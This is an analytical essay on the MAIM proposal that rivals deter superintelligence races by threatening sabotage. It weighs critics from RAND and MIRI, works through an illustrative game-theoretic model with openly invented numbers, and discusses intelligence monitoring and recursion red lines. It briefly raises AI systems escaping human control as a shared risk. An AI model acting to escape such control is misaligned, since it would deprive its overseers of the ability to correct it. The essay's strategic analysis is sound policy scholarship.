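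Fearon's argument also addresses only half of the premise. He has no considered view on AI systems that act for themselves, so a state that expects its rival to lose control will find little reassurance in his chapter. And he concedes that AGI could weaken today's nuclear forces enough to set off a costly and dangerous arms race, even if no leader ever tried a first strike.

Mazarr doubts the argument because he expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, at different times in different fields, with many discoveries taking years to yield any practical advantage. If he is right, no country would gain absolute dominance at a single moment, and a rival would have no obvious time to strike. Wildeford and Delaney add that a country that is behind may be able to keep up by stealing models.

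Forecasts from late 2026 support the small steps more than the long time frame. If AI replaces the best human AI researchers in 2027, as the AI Futures Project now expects, a lead of a few months could equal years of ordinary research. Mazarr and Fearon are more persuasive about what happens outside the computer. A new weapon design still requires manufacturing, training and many decisions by people who disagree. That would give rivals time to respond, and perhaps less reason to attack early.

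Karl Mueller of RAND argues in another chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues that leaders' beliefs matter more than the facts. If Fearon is right but Beijing isn't convinced, China may attack anyway. China may also not be very worried. Mueller suggests its leaders might be content to let the Americans get to AGI first, expecting to copy the technology and put it to better use. They might doubt that Washington could control a system built by a private company. China would then prioritize espionage, and sabotage would be counterproductive because it would damage the research China hoped to copy.

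### Daring to attack

Even if China expects to be at America's mercy, the argument also requires it to prefer sabotage to waiting. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that leaders would see the danger clearly enough, or would risk a war over it if they did. Governments treat training an AI as normal and legitimate, but they regard firing missiles at a data centre as unacceptable.

Threats of retaliation can also deter sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney cite the US nuclear posture review of 2018, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer some risk of American domination to some risk of nuclear war. The commenter who defends MAIM admits that a state could protect its project by threatening all-out retaliation, and calls this plausible though destabilising.

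Such a threat would not cover every attack. Mueller is sure that some limited or ambiguous attacks would carry little or no risk of a nuclear response, although neither side would know exactly where the threshold lay. But attacks that are easy to conceal or deny may also do less damage and fail to stop the project, and a would-be saboteur would be most afraid to make the attacks that might stop it.

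A milder threat, to damage the attacker's own AI projects in return, might not deter a state that is losing. Mueller compares such a state to a chess player who may be quite willing to trade a rook for the opponent's queen.

China's desperation would depend on what it thinks losing the race means. Delaney distinguishes an advantage that lets America win any confrontation from one that lets it win with almost no harm to itself. With only the first, America might decide that overthrowing the Chinese government was not worth the trouble, particularly if a few Chinese nuclear weapons had survived. China would be foolish to count on that restraint, but it might still prefer that risk to a war now.

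Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change once officials grasp the stakes, and they note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Delaney thinks attacks on American soil would seem less outlandish if the United States and China were already fighting over Taiwan. Delaney may be right, but by then the threat of sabotage would no longer be keeping the peace.

### Hundreds of targets

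RAND researchers raised the main objection about capability within days of the paper's release. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) said the threat behind MAIM was not credible. As Mazarr restates the point, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

An attacker would probably need to hit hundreds of targets to cripple a country's whole AI industry. Stopping one fully automated research effort, which is closer to what Hendrycks and colleagues have in mind, might require hitting only the few sites that run it. But a determined government could move the work to other companies' data centres, much as the White House plans to do in *AI 2027*, and the attacker would then have more sites to hit.

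The objection also applies more to missiles than to hacking, and tests by the UK AI Security Institute in 2026 found AI models getting much better at hacking. Fearon presumes that large gains in cyber offence would also bring large gains in defence, since a defender could use the same AI to find its own weaknesses. If so, the advantage may go to whichever side has the better models, which is usually not the side with the most reason to sabotage.

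MIRI doubts that any kind of sabotage would do more than delay a project. A delay might be enough if it let the state that is behind catch up or gave the two governments time to negotiate, but it is much less than the "malfunction" in the name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

### What leaders believe

Hendrycks and Khoja point out that intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on a rival's AI, and that military cyber commands need little excuse to prepare attacks on data centres. They write that many American security analysts already know the arguments and that Chinese analysts are probably just as alert.

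This is good evidence that the means of sabotage will exist, but weaker evidence of how heads of government view AI, and they would have to approve an attack that might start a war. Deterrence also requires each leader to know that the other understands what is at stake. An American president who thinks Beijing regards AI as an ordinary industry has no reason to fear sabotage, even if Chinese analysts have prepared for it thoroughly.

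In 2026 Mazarr found that neither side was thinking in MAIM's terms. American officials assumed they were ahead and could stay ahead. By most accounts, Chinese experts saw a gradual contest in which using AI widely mattered as much as having the best model. Delaney reports that influential people in China are more likely than influential Americans to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. By September, however, a former Obama adviser was publicly urging the United States to consider strikes on Chinese data centres, so the idea had reached at least some people who advise governments.

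If states are late to recognize the danger, one may recognize it before the other. The Chinese government, for example, could suddenly see the danger and attack a project whose owners had never imagined that it was provocative. Deterrence would then have failed, even though the attack would confirm much of what Hendrycks and colleagues say about states' motives.

### Giving way

Even if all four premises are true, the leading state might carry on with its project. Rehman and colleagues argue that halting a project leaves a state essentially as badly off as losing it to sabotage, since either way it has no programme. The state may therefore decide it might as well try. A government that valued success twenty times as much as it minded losing the project would come out ahead on average even with only a one-in-ten chance of escaping sabotage. If it reached superintelligence before the attack,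 it might be able to block the attack altogether.

MIRI concludes that the threat of sabotage alone is probably too weak a deterrent when the stakes are this high. A state would also have to threaten punishment, including attacks on targets unrelated to AI, and this would be much more likely to get out of control. But MIRI acknowledges that governments are often cautious, and that a high chance of losing a huge investment might deter leaders even when the odds favour a gamble.

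Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a state that won't stop. Such a state has to spend money and effort on protection, which slows its research, and it may choose less provocative ways of developing AI. If it rejects every demand for talks and openness, its rivals at least learn what it intends. These effects are plausible, but they would slow the race rather than prevent it. Hendrycks and Khoja also claim that no state would really persist against such a response, but they offer little evidence for this.

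Delaney gives more concrete reasons for expecting America to give way. American voters don't prioritize dominance over China, but they would prioritize avoiding nuclear war if the danger seemed real. China would probably accept limits on its own AI in return. The president might not have to admit to giving in, because the government could present the slowdown as a response to its own safety worries. But hawks could call any concession weakness, and Washington might think China was bluffing, since many of China's past "final warnings" have come to nothing.

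### Whether the race is to blame

RAND's most serious objection is that MAIM would make war more likely. Rehman and colleagues expect each side to watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, because nobody could tell when a rival's AI had become dangerous enough to justify an attack. They call the likely result a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also finds that rivals' progress is harder to observe than the proposal assumes.

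Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would be dangerous in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. In their view, rational states cannot avoid escalation without some cooperation. The proposal adds an agreed escalation ladder, regular talks and inspections, which ought to reduce the danger. They also reject RAND's description of the threat of sabotage as "unilateral and coercive". They think those words describe the bid for total dominance, and that a threat to stop it is self-defence. But a government racing for superintelligence would probably call its own race self-defence too.

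Their answer about the race is strong if states would sabotage each other's projects anyway, because some rules are then better than none. If Wildeford and Delaney are right that most leaders see AI training as normal and strikes on it as unthinkable, the answer is much weaker. In that case, a government that adopted MAIM would be teaching its officials to treat a rival's research as grounds for an attack, and it might create a danger that did not exist before.

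The answer also depends on the alternative. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with an opaque, heavily protected race. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and make those projects better able to survive an attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience. MAIM looks less attractive when compared with a plan like Mazarr's, provided that governments could carry out such a plan. Mazarr thinks there is too little trust between the two countries for promises alone to be enough.

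## When a threat of sabotage deters and when it provokes

Most of the arguments over MAIM depend on how often a state would notice a rival's bid for dominance, how often it would see one that wasn't there, how often its sabotage would work, and how often the victim would find out who did it. The small model below helps show which of these matter most. It is only an illustration, not a published result, and all of its numbers are invented.

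### One state may race, the other watches

State A leads in AI and can either race for superintelligence or hold back. State B watches for signs that A is racing and strikes A's project whenever it sees an alarm. The probability of an alarm is *d* if A races and *f* if it doesn't. A strike stops the project with probability *s*. Whether or not it succeeds, it also does other damage worth *K*, for example by taking down ordinary services in the same data centres. To race, A must invest *I*, and it gains *G* if the project survives.

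If A races, it can expect (1 − *d*·*s*)·*G* − *I* − *d*·*K*. If it holds back, it can expect −*f*·*K*, because B will sometimes strike by mistake. A therefore holds back if

(1 − *d*·*s*)·*G* < *I* + (*d* − *f*)·*K*.

The left side is what A expects to win. The right side is A's investment plus the extra damage it brings on itself by racing. Only the difference between *d* and *f* counts towards that damage, because if B struck just as often when A behaved well, behaving well would not make A any safer.

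B has its own sum to do. Let *q* be the chance that an alarm is true, *L* what B loses if A succeeds, and *a* the chance that A identifies B as the attacker. A strike costs B 10 in effort and another 60 if A identifies it and retaliates, so it pays if

*q*·*s*·*L* > 10 + 60*a*.

Visibility determines *d* and *f*, and attribution determines *a*. Recovery time affects *s*, since a project that is back on schedule in a month hasn't really stopped.

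### Three cases

In each case, *G* and *L* are 100, *I* is 10, *K* is 20, and B initially thinks A is 50% likely to race.

| | Clear view, lasting damage | Poor view, lasting damage | Clear view, quick recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| *d*, *f*, *s* | 0.9, 0.05, 0.9 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.9 | 0.9, 0.05, 0.2 |
| A's expected winnings if B strikes on every alarm | 19 | 46 | 82 |
| A's investment and extra damage | 27 | 16 | 27 |
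| Value of a strike to B | 85 | 60 | 19 |
| Cost of a strike to B if *a* is 0.2 or 0.9 | 22 or 64 | 22 or 64 | 22 or 64 |
| Outcome | A holds back | A races, and B strikes if it can probably stay hidden | A races, and B leaves it alone |

When B can see A's project clearly and sabotage does lasting damage, MAIM works roughly as its proponents hope. A would expect to gain 19 and lose 27 by racing, so it holds back. B's threat is credible because about 95% of its alarms are true, and a strike would be worthwhile even if A were certain to identify B, which would then lose 70. But when A holds back, B still sees a false alarm one time in twenty and attacks a country that has done nothing. That 5% belongs in *p*, the chance of an attack in the earlier formula for the risk of war, even though the threat has deterred A. A's restraint is also fragile, because A would race if it valued superintelligence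 at 143 instead of 100.

When B has a poor view of A, it misses four races in ten and raises a false alarm three times in ten when A isn't racing. A expects to gain 46 and lose 16 by racing, so it races. A third of B's alarms are false, which reduces the value of a strike to 60. B strikes if its chance of being found out is below about 83%, so it strikes at 20% and refrains at 90%. If B can hide its strikes, the result resembles a pattern that MIRI describes as common in tabletop exercises, where the United States and China covertly sabotage each other's AI projects and both still make progress, but more slowly.

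B might strike without waiting for an alarm. It detects racing so poorly that even when there is no alarm, there is still a 36% chance that A is racing. Striking then is worth 33 to B, more than the 22 it would lose by carrying out a well-hidden strike. If B struck with or without an alarm, A would suffer the same damage whether or not it raced, so it would gain nothing by holding back.

B could try to fix this by making its alarm more sensitive. But as Schelling explained in *The strategy of conflict*, a warning system can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull or a seagull for an attacking plane. More money and ingenuity can reduce both errors, but on a given budget, reducing one usually increases the other. Suppose B's more sensitive alarm raises *d* from 0.6 to 0.9 and *f* from 0.3 to 0.6. A still does slightly better by racing (19 against 16), and if it held back, B would attack it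 six times in ten.

In the third case, B has a clear view of A's project but can't do much to stop it, because the project usually recovers. Mazarr doubts that either country could hit enough targets without nuclear weapons, which is a doubt about *s*. Even if a strike has an 80% chance of staying hidden, B would gain 19 from it and lose 22, so B doesn't strike and A races undisturbed.

This peace may not last. Mueller points out in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that making attacks likely to fail doesn't discourage attacks that take few resources, and that some attacks on AI projects would take very few. In the model, B starts striking again once its chance of being identified falls below about 15%. A's project would survive most of these attacks, but the two states would be in a low-level conflict.

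B could also switch from hackers to missiles. Suppose this puts *s* back at 0.9 and makes identification certain. With the model's numbers B would fire, since it would gain 85 from the strike and lose 70. That loss is surely too low for an attack on a nuclear power, and B would not strike if it lost 76 to retaliation instead of 60. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also warn that if projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of ballistic attacks, which they consider dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models.

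### When each side learns what the other does

The fixed 50% chance that A races is the model's weakest part. In the first case A always holds back. If B knew that, it would know every alarm was false and stop striking. A would then have no reason to hold back.

Game theorists call this an inspection game. A tax office has the same problem, because audits waste money if everyone is honest, but people cheat if there are no audits. The usual solution is for both sides to be somewhat unpredictable, so that neither can gain by changing its strategy.

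In the first case, this works out to B striking on about 92% of alarms. If A has a 90% chance of identifying the attacker, A races about 12% of the time. If that chance is only 20%, A races about 2% of the time, because B needs much less evidence before it strikes when it can hide. B then strikes less often overall (about 6% of the time instead of 14%), but three-quarters of its strikes hit A when A isn't racing.

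This partly supports Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that deterrence doesn't need attribution. In the model, strikes that A can't trace make B's threat more credible, but they also make B careless about whom it hits. A must still know that racing brings on the strikes, or it won't learn anything from them.

The other cases change less. In the second case, B would come to expect that A always races, so it would treat every alarm as true. A strike would then be worth 90, and B would attack even if A were very likely to identify it. In the third case, a strike is worth only 20 even if every alarm is true, so B still does nothing if it has a 20% chance of being identified.

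### Nothing more to lose

Rehman and colleagues object that sabotage leaves a state no worse off than giving up its project would, and David Abecassis raises a similar objection. In the model, this amounts to setting *I* and *K* to zero. The right side of A's condition then becomes zero, and A races unless B is certain to stop it.

So the objection holds if the investment and the other damage, *K*, are negligible. In the first case both matter. The investment of 10 alone isn't enough to deter A, whose expected winnings are 19, but adding *K* is.

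There is some reason to think *K* would be more than negligible. MAIM's main red line is an intelligence recursion, and a state that doesn't cross it can go on selling and using ordinary AI, which it couldn't do if its data centres were destroyed. Rehman and colleagues compare sabotage with halting AI development, a much larger sacrifice than Hendrycks and colleagues ask for.

The size of the prize is a harder problem. Suppose A values superintelligence at 1,000 and everything else is as in the first case. A then expects to gain 190 by racing, and *K* would have to exceed about 212 to deter it, more than ten times the original figure. This illustrates MIRI's point about the weakness of mere delay. A threat that large is harder to believe. It would also make every false alarm more damaging and probably make A retaliate more fiercely.

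Hendrycks and Khoja replied that a rival determined to race would at least have to spend heavily on protection. In the model, this spending raises *I*, which discourages racing, but the protection presumably works to some extent, so it also lowers *s*. If protection triples A's investment to 30 and cuts *s* from 0.9 to 0.6, A still narrowly holds back (46 against 47), but if it cuts *s* to 0.5, A races.

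They also expect such a rival to reveal its intentions. That would raise *q* and make B more willing to strike, perhaps rightly, but B would be preparing for deterrence to fail. Their suggestion that states tie threats to especially risky methods is more promising, because A might then pick a slower route to the same prize and B wouldn't need to persuade A to give it up.

### Why the two states can't just make a deal

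If sabotage and racing are both so harmful, why don't A and B negotiate a settlement? *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies an argument from Fearon's 1995 paper to this question. War destroys things that both sides value, so rational states ought to prefer a bargain that roughly reflects who would win. Fearon gave two main reasons why they might fail to reach one. States know more about their own strength and resolve than their rivals do, and have an incentive to misrepresent both. Or they may find a bargain that suits them both but not trust each other to keep it, which is called a "commitment problem". According to the essay, this second reason matters more in the run-up to superintelligence.

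Powell (2006) found that preventive war, preemptive attack and the other commitment problems Fearon described share a basic mechanism, in which power shifts so far and so fast that the side about to gain can't compensate the side about to lose.

For example, suppose two states dispute something worth 100. B has an even chance of winning a war today, and war costs each side 10. Fighting is worth 40 to B, so it would rather accept an even split. But if A is about to get superintelligence, B's chance of winning may soon fall to 5%, and fighting would then be worth less than nothing. A can promise today to keep splitting evenly, but once it is dominant it will have no reason to keep that promise. B does better to fight now unless A can hand over at least 40 immediately, in a form A can't take back.

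Nuclear weapons change this calculation. If war reduces B's payoff by 60, fighting is worth −10 to B even with an even chance of winning, so B would rather submit. This is one way to read Fearon's scepticism that AGI would overturn the nuclear peace. Sabotage complicates this reasoning because it gives B an option between submission and war. A strike that reduces B's payoff by 22 may be worthwhile when a war isn't.

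*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that states would go to war over this. Policymakers have no experience of superintelligence and are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. In the model, this means that B's leaders see *L* as small. But leaders who don't take superintelligence seriously may also underestimate the risk of AI escaping control.

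A could instead try to lower *L* by convincing rivals that it won't abuse its power. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States might do this. Reassurance is unlikely to work if rivals are very confident both that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and that it will use that advantage against them. It is more likely to work if they are unsure, because even imperfect reassurance may then keep their fear below the level at which they would start a war.

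The better B can hide, the more reassurance A needs to provide. In the first case, if B expects a 90% chance that A will identify it, it stops striking once *L* falls from 100 to about 75. If B expects only a 20% chance, *L* has to fall to about 26. Good attribution therefore makes reassurance much easier, but it also weakens B's threat. If B stopped striking and A's promise proved worthless, B would have given up its protection without getting anything in return.

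### Fear of the other side's fear

So far only B has been afraid, but A can also see B preparing to sabotage it and may become afraid too. *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958) examines whether this mutual fear could have a "multiplier" effect, increasing a small initial chance of attack even when both players are rational.

With AI projects, the fear could spread through false alarms. If A expects sabotage, it may cut off outside access, move its most important work to protected sites and hurry to finish before B strikes. This would look much like racing to B. If A's precautions raise the false-alarm rate *f* from 0.05, its value in the first case, to above 0.45, B attacks an innocent A so often that A does better by racing. A's precautions can therefore lead to the racing B feared, even if the prize and the effectiveness of sabotage stay the same.

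Fearon, writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, thinks this sort of mutual fear in an intense crisis is more likely to cause nuclear war than a planned first strike. He also thinks cyber warfare mildly favors peace, because a military that can't be sure whether an enemy has penetrated its systems has less confidence in any complex operation and may be slower to start one. This works only if both sides have roughly equal doubts.

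Wars may also start without anyone deciding to start one. Schelling (1980) argued that a state can deter with a threat that leaves something to chance, by creating a risk it doesn't fully control. Nobody believes a man who threatens to tip over the boat he's in, but people take notice if he rocks it. The risk can be small. If the enemy defies a threat that carries a one-in-twenty chance of all-out war, both sides will probably still avoid that war.

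This makes B's threat more believable than the model implies. B only has to convince A that sabotage might lead to a war neither wants, not that B would choose war over AI. The same risk also deters B, and it is more worrying if states impose it repeatedly. Schelling warned that surviving one such crisis, like surviving one round of Russian roulette, is no evidence that the next will be safe.

Mueller is less worried about accidents because he presumes that wars do not start that way, and he considers the historical evidence for this strong. If he is right, a state that strikes an AI project mainly has to fear deliberate retaliation, which leaders can consider beforehand. But there is very little history of attacks on AI projects, and his argument allows for leaders choosing war because they misunderstand the situation.

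Schelling also distinguished between threats that keep someone from starting and threats that make someone stop. The second kind is harder, because B can wait if A has not moved, but once A is moving, B often has to start hurting it and keep going until it complies. The AI companies are already racing, so B may have to make A stop. That would explain why Hendrycks and his colleagues need an escalation ladder that includes real attacks, and it means MAIM may involve a fair amount of sabotage even if it eventually succeeds.

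### Published models of the race

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) comes closest to modelling sabotage directly. It starts by treating the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if they cooperated. In this game, cooperation produces the most economic growth, but in a single round each country chooses to sabotage the other.

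This doesn't show that a threat of sabotage must fail, because in a single round neither country can wait to see what the other does. Sabotage can therefore only be a way of getting ahead, not a response. Root adds "wonder weapons", repeated rounds and preemptive strikes, each of which makes the competition worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when the model includes the accumulating dangers of AI itself, such as misuse or loss of control.

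*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models the race without sabotage. Two countries each choose a cautious or an accelerated programme, without knowing the other's choice. The country that develops AGI first gets a larger prize than the other. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance is *x*, which is less than half. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss *c*, which represents accidents, misuse and other shared dangers.

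The result depends on whether (0.5 − *x*) times the difference between the two prizes is larger than *c*. With prizes of 100 and 20 and an *x* of 0.25, the product is 20. If *c* is 10, two cautious countries expect 60 each, but either could get 70 by accelerating alone. Both therefore accelerate and end up with 50 each, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is 30, accelerating alone yields only 50, so two cautious countries have no reason to change course. But a country that expects its rival to accelerate still does better by accelerating too. Mutual caution and mutual acceleration are then both stable, and the problem is how to reach mutual caution.

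In these terms, MAIM is an attempt to raise *x*. If B reliably sabotages whoever accelerates, accelerating does less to improve a country's chance of being first. With *x* at 0.45, the product in the example falls from 20 to 4, and a shared cost of 10 is enough to make mutual caution stable. Sabotage that also hits cautious countries wouldn't have this effect, so the result again depends on telling accelerating countries from cautious ones.

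Abraham and colleagues also model the game over many rounds, each with some chance that AGI arrives and ends it. Cooperation is easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and cautious development brings large benefits in the meantime, because a country that cheats loses years of those benefits when its rival stops cooperating. Repetition can therefore help in this model, whereas Root finds that it makes things worse. But it helps less as AGI gets closer, because a country can't punish cheating after the game ends. If the latest forecasts are right, there may not be many rounds left.

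The disagreement over shared danger is sharper. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that superintelligence is a "trust dilemma", in which each state would prefer to hold back if it were confident that the other would too. They reason that two beliefs might motivate a race: that superintelligence brings a decisive military advantage, and that states care most about survival. But these beliefs also imply that the race could end in a great-power war or in a superintelligence that nobody controls.

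Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Suppose that whoever deploys AGI first has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, with a loss of *D* for each side. If A races, it has a 50% chance of winning a prize worth 100, so it expects 50 − 0.1*D*. If it lets B deploy first, it expects 0 − 0.1*D*. The expected loss from disaster is the same either way, so A races however large *D* is. (These numbers are invented, and Tan's own model is about when to deploy.) Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which both sides rush ahead despite expecting a loss, and finds that this region grows as the potential disaster gets worse.

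Tan attributes his disagreement with Abraham and colleagues to timing. They consider countries deciding whether to start a race, while he considers countries already in one, each assuming the other will continue. His explanation seems right, and it suggests that shared danger restrains states only while each still believes its own restraint might make a difference.

Sabotage may deter racing better than shared danger does in Tan's setting, because much of the damage falls on the racer alone and so doesn't cancel out. It works a little like the private liability he recommends, with a rival state in place of a court. A court can look at the evidence before it imposes a penalty, but B has to act on an alarm. In every game Abraham and colleagues analyse, a country wants to accelerate as soon as it believes its rival will.

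## Visibility: whether a state can tell that a rival has crossed the line

In the model, B had one alarm with known error rates. A real intelligence service has to combine evidence on three questions: whether a rival has a large AI project, what the project is doing, and how capable its systems are. MAIM's red lines concern the last two, but most of what a state can observe from a distance shows only that the project exists.

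### Buildings, workloads and capability

Large data centres are hard to hide, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect satellites to find undeclared ones easily. They think an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, with its chips gathered in a desert compound, would inevitably alarm China.

Satellite images can't show what a data center's chips are working on. The same data center can train a new model one week and serve customers the next. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, call AI a "dead zone" for arms control. Its civilian and military uses are often functionally identical, so anyone trying to tell them apart would have to look deep into a country's economic and military secrets.

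Hendrycks and colleagues use compute to track capability and call it the most robust tracker. They cite a correlation of over 95% between the compute that goes into a model and its scores on standard tests. Compute was a reasonable guide in March 2025, but it is a worse one now. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), reported a disclosure by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. Most of the Claude models that the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, which is the threshold in California's and New York's frontier AI laws. Many took far less. In the *AI 2027* scenario, OpenBrain's public model of late 2025 took ten times that threshold.

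According to McCandlish, outsiders tend to overestimate the size of training runs, presumably because they infer it from what the models can do. An analyst who instead inferred a model's ability from the size of its training run would have underestimated it. Companies still need a great deal of compute in total, for experiments, generating training data and later stages of training. Counting a rival's chips therefore gives some idea of how fast it can progress, but not of how capable its models already are.

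Testing a rival's public products shows only the minimum it can do, so it doesn't settle whether the rival has crossed the line either. Anthropic had three unreleased models between August and November 2026. On its in-house index, which combines many tests, the November model scored 186.3, against 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its best public model. That gap is larger than the one between Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. OpenAI also had a stronger model that it had not released.

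### Arnold's four problems

In an August 2025 essay for AI Frontiers, Jason Ross Arnold gives four reasons to think that states will monitor each other poorly.

He thinks that chips, compute and data centres are weak proxies for progress, because new algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data could matter just as much. Anthropic's disclosure supports this view. He proposes tracking all of these, plus talent and energy, but adding indicators doesn't make them easier to observe, and satellites can't detect new algorithms.

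Arnold also expects progress to come in bursts, perhaps too fast for anyone to identify a breakthrough and respond. The most extreme case he mentions is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "fast takeoff", which would last minutes, hours or days. That case is of limited use for judging MAIM, since no arrangement between governments would work that quickly. A burst lasting a few weeks is more troubling, because a government might have time to hear about it and become frightened, but not to check.

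A state also has many places to watch. Arnold counts at least a dozen American developers of frontier models, some with several sites, and more in Europe. He thinks China has the easier job, because American companies' security is lax and an open society is easier to spy on. Chinese companies have close ties to their government and are probably much harder to infiltrate, although foreigners can learn a good deal from the models that many of them publish.

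Watching more developers also creates more chances to be wrong. Suppose an intelligence service watches a dozen developers and has a 5% chance each year of raising a false alarm about any one of them, the rate that counted as a clear view in the model. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm a year is about 46%.

Arnold's last problem is that spying can itself provoke a rival. An agent who can report on a project's progress can usually copy its secrets too, and the victim can't tell which the agent came for. Each side also has reason to spread false information that understates its progress, and if the other side discovers this, the deception looks like preparation for a race. The superpowers tolerated some spying during the Cold War, but Arnold notes that botched missions sometimes nearly caused dangerous escalation. Of the four problems, this seems the most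 awkward for MAIM, because espionage is its first source of information.

### A false alarm and a missed warning

In Arnold's example of a false alarm, American analysts notice that China is stockpiling high-end chips and conclude that it is surging ahead in AI, when it is really preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. The purchases would look the same either way, so the analysts would need to know what the chips were for, which probably requires a source inside the project. Without one, officials have to decide based on the purchases alone. If they choose sabotage, they attack a cloud service, and China learns that holding back in AI does not protect it.

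The release of R1 by the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025 is a real case of a missed warning. The model had cost considerably less than leading American ones and needed much less infrastructure, which its developers partly credited to better algorithms. The release shocked investors. Arnold quotes a report in *The Cipher Brief*, a national security publication, that senior policymakers from both the Biden and Trump administrations professed surprise. According to the report, this suggested that the intelligence agencies had not got beyond initial research on DeepSeek.

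This suggests an intelligence failure but doesn't prove one. Officials may profess surprise for their own reasons, and outsiders can't easily tell a warning that nobody read from no warning. The stakes were also low, since R1 was not a bid for dominance and the United States lost nothing by learning about it late.

Outsiders learned of the model because DeepSeek published it, which is worrying because a company that kept such a model for its own research would have gone unnoticed for longer. The episode also gave analysts a reason to distrust reassuring evidence. An analyst surprised once by a cheap model from a company with few chips may start to suspect a breakthrough at every modest data centre, and so miss fewer real breakthroughs but raise more false alarms.

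### An intelligence recursion as the trigger

MAIM's main red line is an intelligence recursion, which Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish from today's AI-assisted research. They write that even a tenfold speedup from a recursion would fit a decade of AI development into a year. One might expect a rival to notice progress that fast.

David Abecassis, who wrote MIRI's critique, doubts that there would be a clear moment when a rival crosses the line. AI's help to researchers grows smoothly, so no single step seems to justify an attack. He compares this to "salami slicing", in which an aggressor takes what it wants in pieces too small to fight over. A company might also cross the line without meaning to, because a model that is better at programming is usually more useful for AI research, and developers can't reliably predict how good their next model will be or how much they can improve it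 after its main training.

*AI 2027* shows how hard the wording would be to apply. In June 2027, OpenBrain makes about a year's worth of algorithmic progress every month, and most of its human researchers can no longer usefully contribute. But research would slow by half if they all left, so on a literal reading of "fully autonomous", OpenBrain hasn't crossed the line. By September, it makes that much progress every week, and the humans can barely follow. A rival that waited until then would have about three months before superintelligence. A company could also avoid crossing a literal line by keeping a few human researchers.

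Abecassis's next objection is that a state that reacts to a recursion is reacting about as late as it can, since the same AIs it accepts as ordinary programmers might soon produce a decisive weapon. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put months to years between recursion and superintelligence, which would leave plenty of time to disrupt the recursion.

*AI 2027* gives a similar timescale of months, with a superhuman AI researcher in August 2027 and superintelligence in December. Its forecasters think progress that year could plausibly be about five times faster or slower, so what takes a year in the story might take ten weeks or five years.

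Months may not be enough. Barnett and Scher write that countries have to detect and respond to dangerous development faster than a rival can secretly get past the permitted level. Suppose a recursion takes 17 weeks. If a spy's report takes six weeks to arrive, analysts spend four confirming it and leaders take four more to decide, the saboteurs have three weeks left. If the recursion takes half as long, it ends while the analysts are still at work. These numbers are invented, but none of the delays seems unusually long for a government considering an attack on a nuclear power.

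An earlier red line would leave more time, and both sides are open to one. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a recursion may turn out to be too late a trigger and suggest that inspections could support earlier ones. Abecassis wants to draw the line at making advanced chips or concentrating them in data centres, which outsiders could monitor, even though this would delay some of AI's benefits. Anthropic's small training runs make such a line harder to draw than it seemed in 2025. A limit on the size of a run that was low enough to catch the best models would also catch many harmless ones.

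MIRI also objected that the approach is circular, because a state needs inspections to make the threat that is supposed to win it inspections. Abecassis sees one way out of this, which is for a state to threaten things with no clear connection to dangerous AI until its rival allows inspections. He says this appears to be unprecedented and expects governments to resist it as blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja would instead start with what each state can do alone and develop verification from there. That avoids the circularity if spies can see enough at the start to make the first threats believable.

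### Whether a vague line is good enough

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that deterrence does not need a precise line. Nobody knows exactly how destructive a cyberattack on the American power grid would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, yet rivals seem unwilling to test the limit. Courts likewise apply imprecise standards such as "reasonable". Hendrycks and Khoja concede that "AGI" is too vague to be a useful threshold, but they say governments could start with a somewhat vague line and keep discussing how they would respond to particular developments.

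The power grid is only partly comparable. If someone shut down the American grid, everyone would know, and only the response would be uncertain. With a recursion, the watching state might not know that anything had happened. Vagueness could still help with deterrence, because a cautious government that doesn't know where the line is may stay well away from it. But it doesn't help officials in the watching state decide whether an intelligence report shows that a rival has crossed the line.

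Talks would help with this, most of all for developments that both sides can see. A government could clearly threaten to attack if AIs did 95% of a rival's research, but the threat would be very hard to act on because the government would struggle to tell when the rival had reached that level.

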